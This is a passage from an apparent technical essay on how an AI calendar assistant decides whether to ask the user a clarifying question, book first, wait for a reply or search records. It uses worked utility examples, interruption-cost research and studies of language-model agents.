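### Booking first and waiting for a correction

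The calculation so far assumes that a booking is final. In practice, Nadia can move the meeting, so the assistant could book Tuesday and let her object.

Suppose answering a question lowers Nadia's utility by 1 and moving the meeting lowers it by 2. If the assistant asks first, her utility is 10 − 1 = 9. If it books Tuesday first, her utility is 10 if she likes Tuesday and 10 − 2 = 8 if she has to move the meeting, so her expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. The assistant should book without asking, because Nadia would have to answer a question every time but move the meeting only when the guess is wrong.

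Now suppose the invitations have gone out and the colleagues have arranged their day around the meeting, so moving it would reduce its value to her by 8. If Tuesday is wrong, moving the meeting would leave her with 10 − 8 = 2, while keeping a slot she dislikes gives her 4, so she keeps it. Booking first is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and asking first is still worth 9, so the assistant should ask. The assistant also can't learn her preference by waiting for a correction, because she won't make one.

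The average loss from booking first is therefore 0.3 times the loss from moving the meeting or the 6 points she loses by putting up with it, whichever is smaller. Asking a question loses 1 point, so the assistant should book first if moving the meeting loses less than about 3.3 points. It can often keep the loss from moving below that by waiting a few hours before sending the invitations.

Booking first is less attractive once the drawbacks of corrections are included. If the user notices a wrong slot only half the time and otherwise keeps it, booking first is worth 8.8 instead of 9.4, which is slightly worse than asking. If she always notices but each of the two colleagues also loses a point when the meeting moves, the total is again 8.8, so an assistant that counts only its user's effort will rely on corrections too much.

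Earlier work on clarifying questions mostly ignored corrections, because researchers assumed the conversation ended once the assistant answered. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accounted for corrections in REVOIR, their system for choosing between asking and acting. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of its leading hypothesis, which would be 30% in Nadia's case. It then simulates what the user would say and how much better its second attempt would be.

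They tested this on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film that has been remade several times. Simulated users either had to accept the first answer or could correct it. Allowing corrections roughly halved the number of questions REVOIR asked with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. With the most generous limits on message length, it went from 5.6 questions per conversation to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. With the tightest limits, questions and corrections combined rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. A rival method that kept asking until it was sufficiently certain went from 3.9 questions to 9.9 questions and almost 2 corrections. Its decision to keep asking depended only on certainty, so it did not take into account whether corrections were easy to make.

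An assistant can sometimes avoid the choice by covering several possibilities at once. In the same experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than by asking, because it listed every actor who might have been meant. The scheduling equivalent would be to hold both slots in everyone's calendar until Nadia chooses, which would help her but block her colleagues' time. The factual task had no such drawback, because its scoring rules didn't penalize answers for length or for covering other meanings of the question.

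### Answers that help later, or only in pairs

A question that isn't worthwhile for one meeting may be worthwhile for ten. Suppose the burden of asking Nadia whether she generally prefers mornings is 3, because she would have to stop and think about it. The answer is worth only 1.8 for the current meeting, so the assistant shouldn't ask for that meeting alone. But if ten meetings over the next few months will involve a similar choice between a morning and an afternoon, and she would silently put up with the wrong slot each time, a true answer is worth 10 × 1.8 = 18.

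That total applies only if the assistant can't learn her preference without asking. Suppose moving a meeting counts as a loss of 2, she always moves the ones she dislikes, and one move is enough to settle the matter. Booking first then has an expected loss of only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 over all ten meetings, compared with 3 for asking. Real corrections usually give the assistant only partial information, since moving one Tuesday meeting doesn't prove that she dislikes mornings. Asking about lasting preferences is therefore most useful when her behaviour rarely reveals them, such as when she dislikes a slot but accepts it to avoid a fuss.

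If each question has to be worth asking for the current meeting alone, PTIME's designers may well have been right to drop questions asked purely for learning. Their decision is less clearly right for an assistant that someone will use for years, although the user's preferences may change in that time and outdated answers can do harm.

Looking only one question ahead can also make useful questions appear worthless. For example, in a different week the best free slot might be worth 6. Wednesday at noon would be worth 10 if Nadia is willing both to leave a seminar early and to work through lunch, and 0 otherwise. The assistant assigns a 50% probability to her accepting each, independent of the other.

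If the assistant asks only about the seminar, it will book the free slot whatever she answers, because even after a yes, Wednesday is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than 6. The question therefore has no value by itself, and by the same reasoning, neither does the one about lunch. But there is a one in four chance that she would agree to both, which would raise the utility from 6 to 10, so the two questions together are worth 0.25 × 4 = 1. The assistant would ask the second question only after a yes to the first, so it would ask 1.5 questions on average. The pair is therefore worth asking if each question reduces utility by less than about 0.67.

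Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR both look one question ahead, so neither would ask about the seminar or lunch. They repeat the calculation after each answer, so they can ask several questions in a row, but each question has to be worth asking even if it is the last. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that this is short-sighted and call for efficient ways to look further ahead. This is hard because the number of possible conversations grows quickly. With five candidate questions and three possible answers to each, an assistant has 15 outcomes to evaluate one step ahead, 225 two steps ahead and 3,375 three steps ahead. In this example, a simpler solution is to ask about both conditions at once: "Could you leave the seminar early and work through lunch on Wednesday?"

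### Two tests with language models

The formulas require probabilities, which an assistant built on a language model has to get from the model. Dong and colleagues prompt the model to assign a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, they have it predict the user's possible answers and revise the probabilities for each answer. The program then calculates the value of information, subtracts a fixed penalty per question, and asks only if the result is positive. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice to keep the calculation manageable.

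The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In a guessing game, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess had a utility of 1. In medical diagnosis, it chose among 15 diseases using records of real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis had a utility of 10. In the flight task, it saw five of a user's past choices and predicted which of three new flights the user would want. In the shopping task, it bought a product after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the request.

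The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison was demanding, because the researchers tuned the fixed numbers and the thresholds for each condition, whereas their own method had nothing to tune. The results for Gemini on a mix of the animal and medical tasks show why tuning mattered:

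| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Its utility | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changed almost every time the penalty for asking did, so a threshold that worked well at one penalty would have been wrong at another. The value-of-information method adjusted without being retuned and had its largest advantage, 1.36 points, at a penalty of 0.05. But it did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties, and at 0.20 it did worse than never asking. With accurate probabilities, it shouldn't do worse than never asking on average, since it asks only when it expects to gain. The model probably overestimated how much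 its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, which accounted for most of the utility.

The researchers also gave their method an advantage that a real assistant wouldn't have. They set the penalty for asking a question, gave the program that figure and used it to score the results. They also supplied the candidate questions and actions. So the experiment shows that the calculation works well when someone has already provided most of its inputs.

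REVOIR is based on a fuller theory, the assistance game, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues take from 2016 work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In this game, a person and an assistant share a score that depends on what the person wants, which only the person knows. In the conversational version, they take turns sending messages or acting. Their score is the utility of the final result minus a penalty for the effort the person puts into reading and answering questions and correcting mistakes.

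An assistance game treats asking, acting and accepting a correction alike, with each worth what it adds to the shared score. An assistant rewarded only for filling in calendar entries would lose by asking or by having a booking undone. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing from a booking that Nadia doesn't want, so a correction gives it useful information about the score it is trying to raise. But the theory needs a description of how she behaves, including how she would answer a question depending on what she wanted. REVOIR uses a language model to simulate her. In the factual task, when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess", REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers of the methods tested, provided its first answer was final.

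Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' second experiment, the breakfast task, used a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects. When given example user profiles, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles were among the examples and 56% for new users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a version that always asked.

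REVOIR asked few questions even though the researchers set the penalty for each at only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. It stopped because the answers it considered no longer led to a better meal, not because of the penalty. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the method weighs a serious interruption against a serious mistake.

Reasoning for longer may not make a model better at deciding when to ask. In the factual task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4 mini choose whether to ask or answer, and varied how much it reasoned first. Above the lowest levels of reasoning effort, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. It appears to have used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to the question as it understood it, which doesn't help if it has misunderstood. Similarly, assistants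 rarely asked about standing preferences in Wu and colleagues' tests. However, GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

Neither study involved calendars. Dong and colleagues' flight task comes closest, since departure times and prices resemble what people weigh when choosing a meeting time, but booking a flight doesn't require other people to change their schedules. Both studies also scored each task separately, so they didn't test whether an answer given in one task helped with later tasks.

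### Where the utilities come from

An obvious objection is that nobody has measured these numbers. Nadia has never said that a good slot is worth 10 points and a bad one 4, or that moving a meeting takes away 2 points, and she would probably be baffled if asked. If the utilities are invented, so are the thresholds, however precise they look, and a simple rule might be less misleading.

Horvitz's reply is that simple rules also imply utilities. LookOut's users could set utilities for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly, but he pointed out that a threshold set directly still implies some set of utilities. Suppose the choice is between acting and doing nothing. If a wanted booking gains G and an unwanted one loses L, acting is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, so the threshold is L / (G + L). A 90% threshold therefore implies that an unwanted booking is nine times as bad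 as a wanted one is good, and a 50% threshold implies that the loss and the gain are equal. Even "always ask on a conflict" assumes that every conflict is worth a question, and writing such assumptions down as numbers at least lets people disagree with them.

This is a good answer to the complaint that utilities are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that an assistant can estimate them well enough. For everyday bookings, rough estimates are often enough. In Nadia's case, the assistant is 70% sure, the booking can't be moved, and asking takes away 1 point, so asking is right whenever the gap between a good slot and a bad one is more than about 3.3 points. The assumed gap was 6, so asking would still be right if the true gap were only slightly more than half that. Errors near the threshold also do little harm. If the true gap were 3, asking would be a mistake, but it would leave her only 0.1 points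 worse off than booking at once.

An assistant can badly underestimate the harm of a bad slot if the user has a hard constraint it doesn't know about. It might expect a loss of 6 points when the actual loss would be 60. It should therefore assign a small probability to a very bad outcome. A 2% chance of losing 60 points adds 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points to the value of a question that would reveal the problem, which by itself justifies asking if the penalty for a question is 1 point. Without this precaution, an assistant that is confident about Nadia's ordinary preferences would never ask about the school run. Once she has answered, it can store the constraint and stop asking.

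The assistant can also revise its utility estimates based on what the user does. If moving a meeting takes Nadia about 2 points' worth of effort and she does it anyway, she must prefer the new slot by more than 2 points. If she tells the assistant to stop asking about such things, it learns how much questions bother her, which it needs to estimate as much as the utility of the slots. Dong and colleagues add that users should always be free to decline a question or tell the assistant to go ahead without an answer, whatever the calculation recommends.

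A designer could reasonably compromise between hand-set thresholds and a full calculation on every request by using rough utilities to work out a threshold for each kind of calendar action. There are only a few kinds, such as holding a slot, sending an invitation, moving a meeting and declining one. The full calculation is most useful when the stakes vary within one kind, as they do between a catch-up that Nadia could easily move and a client meeting that she couldn't.

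## What a question costs the user and when to put it

Whether a question is worth asking depends partly on its bother cost, which is the effort, time and interruption it imposes on the user. The examples so far have assumed a figure for this cost. If the assistant's figure is too low, it will pester Nadia, and if it is too high, it will guess when it should ask. The right figure also changes during the day.

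The bother cost has four parts. Nadia has to notice the question, which takes a moment even if she ignores it. She has to work out an answer, which is quick for "Tuesday or Thursday?" and slower for "Do you generally prefer mornings?" Then she has to remember where she was in her earlier task. If the question irritates her, she may also be less willing to answer the next one.

Simpler wording makes a question easier to answer, and waiting for a better moment protects the user's concentration, but neither has the other's benefit. The user's irritation is the easiest to miss because it shows only in how she treats later questions.

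### What experiments on interruption measured

Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether some moments are better than others for interrupting people at a computer. They first showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to note where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be between steps that most viewers recognised, and the worst would be in the middle of a step. Then 16 students edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web for publications. A full-screen window interrupted them at a predicted good moment, a predicted bad moment, a random moment or not at all. It showed the opening of a news story, and they had to pick the best of three headlines immediately.

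Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher when the program interrupted the students at the bad moments rather than the good ones. The students also rated the program 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at good moments. Timing had no significant effect on how long they spent on the main task or how quickly they returned to it, although the log recorded only whole seconds and could have missed small differences.

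The evidence is stronger for avoiding bad moments than for seeking the best one. Good and random moments differed significantly only in how much time pressure people felt. Some of the annoyance came from the window itself, which covered the video clip people were trying to watch. A small banner from a calendar would probably annoy people less.

Interruptions can also make people more stressed and frustrated without slowing their work. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people play a human-resources manager answering 12 emails in each of three rounds. In two of the rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question. Participants took 22.8 minutes to answer the emails without interruptions and 20.3 to 20.6 minutes with them, not counting the time spent on the interruptions, and made no more errors when interrupted. But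 stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues think people worked faster, and wrote less, to make up for the time they expected to lose.

In one interrupted round the supervisor asked about human resources, the subject of the emails, and in the other about unrelated matters such as hot dogs for the company party. The topic made no significant difference to working time or stress, so an assistant shouldn't assume that a question about meetings is harmless just because Nadia is already dealing with her calendar.

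A later experiment found nearly the opposite. Conard and Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, gave 110 undergraduates a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle and interrupted some of them with a word search. Those who worked without interruption finished 26% faster than those who stopped once for four minutes, and 30% faster than those who stopped four times for one minute each. People who stopped four times reported more stress than those who never stopped, but both groups reported little. The results may differ because people can save time by writing shorter emails but can't reduce the number of pieces in a jigsaw. Conard and Marsh also cite earlier studies in which people sped up after interruptions to simple or repetitive tasks.

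Lost time alone is therefore a poor measure of how much an interruption bothers someone. If an assistant had recorded only working time, interruptions would have appeared to be good for the participants in Mark and colleagues' study.

Studies of AI assistants also support interrupting users between pieces of work. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 times when an AI programming assistant stepped in uninvited. Programmers engaged with it 53% of the time, ignored or missed it 35%, and found it disruptive 12%. Stepping in between sub-tasks worked best overall. Programmers engaged 73% of the time after changing several lines and 67% after running the program. The exception was stepping in after each completed block of code, which happened so often that programmers ignored about half of the assistant's signals.

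People also forgive bad timing more easily when the message is relevant. In a study of *Pro²Assist* (2026), an assistant that guides people through practical tasks step by step, some participants noticed that it interrupted them mid-step but found this acceptable because the interruptions were mostly early reminders of something they would need. A participant who had done the task before was less patient with late instructions. Both studies involved offers of help, though, whereas a question requires effort from the user.

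### Fleming's formula

Scheduling research has a formula for bother cost, which Le and colleagues took from earlier work by Michael Fleming. It first adds up the questions the user has already received:

BSF = Σ c(q) × β^e(q)

BSF stands for "bother so far", c(q) is the effort of answering question q, and e(q) is the time since the assistant asked it. The discount factor β is at most 1, and a lower value makes the bother from old questions fade faster. In Le and colleagues' example, the effort is 2 for rating one two-hour period and 3 for rating a four-hour period, because one question about two periods should bother people less than two separate questions.

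The formula then turns this sum into a bother cost that depends on w, the user's willingness to answer questions, from 0 for an unwilling user to 10 for a very willing one:

B = (10 − w) + (1 − α^BSF) / (1 − α), where α = 1.26 − 0.05w

The term 10 − w is the cost of bothering the user for the first time, and the rest of the formula describes how that cost grows. Each new question adds less than the one before when α is below 1, and more when α is above 1.

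Suppose the assistant asks 20 questions that each take an effort of 1, and that none of them fade, so BSF is 20. For a middling user with w = 5, α is 1.01 and the second term is (1.01²⁰ − 1) / 0.01, or about 22. Adding 5 for the first bother gives 27. The same calculation for other users and shorter series gives:

| Questions asked | Very willing (w = 10) | Middling (w = 5) | Unwilling (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
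| 1 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 15.5 | 44.9 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 27.0 | 397.4 |

Unlike a fixed penalty per question, the formula accounts for differences in how people lose patience. The twentieth question alone adds about 81 points for the unwilling user, about 1.2 for the middling user, and almost nothing for the very willing one.

But Le and colleagues chose the constants rather than measuring them. Their stated aim was a curve that is nearly straight for a middling user and bends up or down for the others. Some of the consequences are hard to believe. A very willing user's total cost can never exceed about 4.2, so an assistant could ask her a thousand questions at hardly any extra cost. For the unwilling user, the first question adds 11 points, the second adds only 1.3, and no question adds more than the first until the twelfth.

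An assistant also can't compare these numbers directly with the value of information. The 27 points are on Fleming's scale and the 10 points for a slot Nadia likes are on another, so someone has to decide how to convert between them. The assistant should then compare the value of a question with the amount that question adds to the bother cost, not with the total bother cost.

Fading also greatly reduces the bother cost. Suppose the unwilling user receives one question a day and each question's effect halves daily. BSF then never rises above 2, and the bother cost after 20 questions is about 12 instead of 397. Because BSF can fall between questions when there is fading, it is a better measure of how bothered the user is now than of the total bother the questions have caused.

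### Estimating one user's bother cost

An assistant could start with a rough guess of how much its questions burden Nadia, then correct it by tracking how long she takes to answer, how often she dismisses a question, and whether her answers get shorter or stop after a busy week. A reply is weaker evidence than it seems that the assistant was right to interrupt her. She has already lost her train of thought by the time she decides whether to reply, so her reply shows only that answering was worth the remaining effort.

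Choices about whole categories of questions are more informative. Suppose Nadia turns off questions about routine catch-ups. The assistant then gets one catch-up in ten wrong, and she loses 2 points each time she moves one, an average of 0.2 points per catch-up. If she sees this and still leaves the questions off, a question about a catch-up must bother her by more than 0.2 points. If she turns them back on, it probably bothers her by less. The assistant can then measure how much a question bothers her in the same points it uses for meetings.

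*Effective Interaction Strategies for Adaptive Reminding* (Weber and Pollack, 2007) proposes learning from what users do after a reminder. It builds on a system that received a slightly negative payoff for every reminder, a large positive one when the user completed the activity, and a very negative one when the activity went wrong. The system could learn from these payoffs when a reminder was worth sending, and Weber and Pollack planned to have it learn whether a particular user responds better to, for example, an email or a pop-up. However, the designers chose the payoff for each reminder, so this method can find reminders that work but doesn't measure how much they bother the user. To measure that, the assistant could randomly vary the number or timing of its unimportant questions and see when Nadia begins to ignore them.

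The estimate will go out of date whatever the method. *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users*, a University of Waterloo thesis that builds on Fleming's work, proposes periodically refreshing the values that describe users and tasks so that the program can adjust whom it asks. The thesis applies this to healthcare, where circumstances change quickly, but Nadia's willingness to answer could also change between a quiet Monday and the day before a board meeting.

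Simulated users are a doubtful source for these numbers. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) describes using language models in place of people to repeat a field study of when people at home would accept a conversation with a smart speaker. The simulated acceptance rates didn't match the original ones, although they came closer for activities that demand concentration, such as studying.

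### Holding a question for a natural break

Suppose a question about the two slots is worth 1.8 points to Nadia before the bother cost, as in the earlier example where the booking is final. The bother cost is 2.5 points now, because she is in the middle of a report, but would be 1 point at her next break. Asking now would leave her 0.7 points worse off than booking Tuesday without asking, while asking at the break would leave her 0.8 points better off, minus anything she loses by waiting. The assistant should hold the question until the break if she is likely to lose less than 0.8 points by waiting, and otherwise book Tuesday without asking.

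Adamczyk and Bailey suggested a similar policy for what they called an attention manager. The manager would normally hold an interruption until the user was free. For anything urgent, it would look for the best moment before a deadline and use the least intrusive signal that the user would still notice.

It is harder for an assistant to recognise a good moment to ask than to wait for one. In the 2004 experiment, a person watched each participant's screen and triggered the interruption by hand. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) pointed out in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* that existing systems for deciding when to interrupt had no access to the user's task. A calendar shows when a meeting ends, which is often a break, but an empty hour may be when Nadia does her most demanding work. When she opens the calendar, she may already be looking for an answer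 to the same question, or just checking a room number on her way out.

If the assistant can't find a break, avoiding the beginning of a task may still help. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that messages arriving early in a search task were more likely than those arriving late to make people forget what they were looking for.

### Putting several questions together

Asking Nadia several questions together saves effort because she has to notice them and return to work only once. Suppose noticing a question takes 0.2 points of effort, answering it takes 0.4 and returning to work takes 0.9. Four separate questions then take 4 × 1.5 = 6 points, while four asked together take 0.2 + 4 × 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.7 points. Batching therefore helps most when the questions are quick to answer and the interruption takes a lot of effort.

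Fleming's formula instead favors spreading questions out, because it lets bother fade between them. If half of the effect wears off each day, four questions over four days add about 12.1 points of bother for the unwilling user, while four at once add about 15.8. The formula describes irritation and has no separate term for returning to work after an interruption. The better policy therefore depends on whether a particular user minds being interrupted more than being given a long list of questions.

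The experiments don't establish how much working time a batch of questions saves. In Conard and Marsh's study, four one-minute interruptions slowed people down only slightly more than one four-minute interruption, and the difference wasn't significant. If that held for calendar questions, a batch would save less working time than calculated. But the participants were solving a jigsaw, which is not like office work, and the interruptions were word searches, which don't require people to think about their own plans.

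Batching also makes it harder to skip questions that an earlier answer has made unnecessary, such as the one about working through lunch once Nadia has refused to leave the seminar early. A good batch therefore combines unrelated questions, such as where to hold Tuesday's meeting and whether to accept an invitation for Friday, and leaves out any that might not be needed after another is answered. The assistant also has to send the batch before the most urgent question expires.

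### Searching the records first

The assistant might be able to find the answer without asking Nadia. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this choice for several AI agents working for one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on that information, or send a question and carry on.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that Nadia's answer is on record and that, if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. Out of 100 such cases, 60 have the answer on record and the first search finds 30 of them. Of the 70 cases that remain, 30 still have an answer to find, and the second search finds 15, or 21%. That leaves 55 cases, of which 15 have an answer, and the third search finds 7.5 on average, or 14%. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

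q(k) = pr(1 − r)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − r)^k)

Here p is the chance that the answer is on record, and r is the chance that a search finds an answer that is on record. The chance that the next search succeeds falls from 0.30 to 0.21 to 0.14 because each failure makes it more likely that the answer is not on record.

When to stop depends on the costs of delay, searching, notifying the person and answering. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, with the same 60% and 50%, the person is available half of the time, and the costs are 1 for each period of delay, 1 for an answer and 0.1 for a search. An agent with nothing else to do should ask immediately if notifying the person costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8. Once it has asked, it should keep searching while the person is unavailable, until five searches have failed. If it finds the answer before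 the person replies, it can withdraw the question, so the person is notified but doesn't have to answer.

An agent can be right to ask sooner when it has other work to do while it waits for an answer. Nadia's assistant could send its question and draft the agenda while it waits, whereas searching would delay the agenda. In another example, adding one unit of such work means the person has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%, even though the agent behaves optimally in both cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

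### Several agents sharing one person

If one agent is arranging Nadia's client meeting while others plan her trip and organise a workshop, every answer she gives one of them keeps the others waiting. The most urgent question isn't always the best one to show her first. Suppose task A is the most urgent but has a 75% chance of being settled by a search, and task B is less urgent and has a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, she should answer A first. If there is also a less urgent task C, which only she can settle, she should answer B first, because A's agent can search in the meantime and will probably find its answer, leaving her free for C.

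Calculating the best plan exactly becomes impractical as tasks are added, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It solves each task as though it had the person to itself and then solves each pair of tasks exactly. If Vᵢ is the lowest expected cost of task i alone and Vᵢⱼ is that of tasks i and j together, the estimate for the whole set is:

V = Σ Vᵢ + Σ (Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ)

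The second sum adds up, over every pair, the extra cost of sharing the person. For example, suppose two agents have finished their other work, only Nadia can answer their questions, and she is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average. If each period of delay on it costs 1, sharing her attention costs 2. In every period, the policy chooses the actions with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future costs.

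Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. On average, its cost was within 0.07% of the best possible. It was 18% lower than with a rule that always asked about the most urgent task, 29% lower than with searching once before asking, and 31% lower than with asking in random order. Most of this reduction came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking within each task. The full policy's cost was only 1.1% lower than that of a version that ignored the competition for the person's attention, though the gap grew to 12% with 48 tasks. For someone with three or four open requests, getting each decision roughly right seems to matter more than coordinating them.

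Wang and colleagues also ran the policy with real language-model agents choosing suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, it saved an average of 11% compared with the version that ignored the competition. This average was close to what the model predicted, but results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks.

In the model, answers and search results are always correct. In reality, Nadia might misread a question, and an old email about a job she no longer has could lead the assistant to confidently choose the wrong slot. The cost of a search also covers only computing and tools, not any objection she has to the assistant reading her private correspondence.

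The agents in the model also never act on a guess, although booking Tuesday and moving the meeting later is often the best option for Nadia. Wang and colleagues say that allowing this would make the decision a choice between preventing errors and repairing them. They also assume that the person answers one question at a time and that availability in one period doesn't help predict availability in the next. But people often answer several questions in one sitting, so an assistant should have all its questions ready when Nadia starts.

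### How late a question can be

Waiting for a break to ask is risky if the assistant keeps working on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing information from 84 tasks and giving it back to the AI agent at different stages. They defined the stages relative to the number of actions an agent took when it had full instructions from the start. In over 6,000 runs, four models worked on tool-use tasks, and three of them also did simulated office work and repaired code.

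The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded for two kinds of missing information, the goal (what the agent should produce) and the input (the data it should use).

| When the information arrived | Goal, tool use | Input, tool use | Goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
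| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% of the way through, learning it no longer helped. Missing inputs did less damage, perhaps because the agents could find some of them on their own. In code repair, even a very late explanation of the goal was much better than none. Gulati and colleagues claim in their summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking, but their full results show this only in some conditions. The samples were small, with 18 to 28 combinations of task and model per column. Timing made little difference in the office tasks, where even fully informed agents usually failed.

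They explain the decline with a limit on what an answer can be worth:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If half of what it has done depends on which slot Nadia prefers, her answer can be worth at most half of what it was worth at the start. This assumes the agent can't undo those actions. A calendar assistant can easily remove a private hold on Tuesday, but it can't undo a colleague's decision to rearrange her childcare. It can therefore compare rooms or draft an agenda before asking about the slot, as long as it asks before anyone else acts on the booking.

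Current models may not time their questions well without help, though newer ones may do better. In 300 office sessions in which models could ask questions at any point, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking more often didn't guarantee success, since Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%.

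### When the user doesn't answer

Even a well-timed question may get no reply. Electric Elves, a research project from around 2000, gave members of a research group software agents that helped make decisions about their meetings. If a user didn't answer, the agent could keep waiting, which held up everyone else, or decide without the user's input. According to Wang and colleagues, Scerri and others approached this problem in 2002 by letting an agent hand a decision to a person and later revise that transfer of control, taking into account how uncertain the response time was and how it affected the team.

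Nadia's assistant can use the same reasoning to decide how long to wait for a reply. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she is at her desk, where she has a 50% chance of replying each hour, and a 40% chance that she is away for the day. Each silent hour makes it more likely that she is away, so the chance of a reply in the next hour falls from 0.30 to 0.21 to 0.14, just as it does for repeated searches. A correct answer is worth 1.8 points, and each hour of delay subtracts 0.3 points because her colleagues can't plan around the meeting.

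Waiting for the first hour is worth 0.30 × 1.8 = 0.54 points, which is more than the 0.3 points lost to an hour's delay. The second hour is worth about 0.39 points and the third about 0.25, so the assistant should wait two hours and then book Tuesday. If it holds both slots in the meantime, each hour's delay loses only 0.1 points, and it should wait four hours.

Slow replies also make the question less worth sending. It would be worth 1.8 points with an immediate answer, but Nadia has only a 45% chance of answering within two hours, which reduces its value to 0.81. Subtracting 0.51 for the expected delay leaves 0.30 points before the bother cost, so the question may not be worth sending when she is probably away.

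The assistant also shouldn't treat silence as agreement. *Designing for the Moment* (2026) summarises field studies in which people often used alerts just to stay informed and put off acting on them. Nadia may have seen the question and decided to answer later. Sending it again would interrupt her a second time, and the reminder might annoy her more than the original question did.

The assistant can avoid some of this by stating a default in its question, such as "At three o'clock I'll book Tuesday at 9:00 unless you'd prefer Thursday." Nadia can then ignore the message if Tuesday suits her, and her colleagues know when they will get an answer. The default should be easy to reverse, since she may not read the message until the evening. If both slots could break a hard constraint, the assistant should keep holding both after three o'clock and tell her colleagues that the time isn't settled.

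## Choosing which question to ask

A language model can write twenty plausible questions about Nadia's meeting in a few seconds, but she may tolerate only one. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing which one to ask. Some rank questions by how much the assistant would learn about Nadia from the answers, and others by how much the answers would improve her bookings, so the best question under one rule can be worthless under another.

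### Asking for the most information

An assistant can ask whichever question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. This expected reduction is the expected information gain, a measure that statisticians have used to design experiments since Dennis Lindley's work in the 1950s. It depends on entropy, a number for how uncertain a belief is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possibilities, p is the probability of each, and the result is in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit. At 70/30 the entropy is 0.88 bits, at 90/10 it is 0.47, and when one possibility is certain it is 0.

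The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of the assistant's belief now, minus its average entropy after the answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use an equivalent formula that is often easier to calculate:

EIG = H(answer) − average H(answer, given what the user wants)

The formula measures how hard the answer is to predict and subtracts how hard it would be to predict if the assistant already knew what the user wanted. In the question about mornings and afternoons, the assistant has a 70% belief that Nadia prefers mornings, and her answers are right nine times in ten. She therefore has a 66% chance of saying "mornings", which gives her answer an entropy of 0.92 bits. If the assistant already knew her preference, the one-in-ten chance of a slip would leave 0.47 bits. The question therefore yields about 0.46 bits, roughly half of the 0.88 bits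 of uncertainty the assistant started with.

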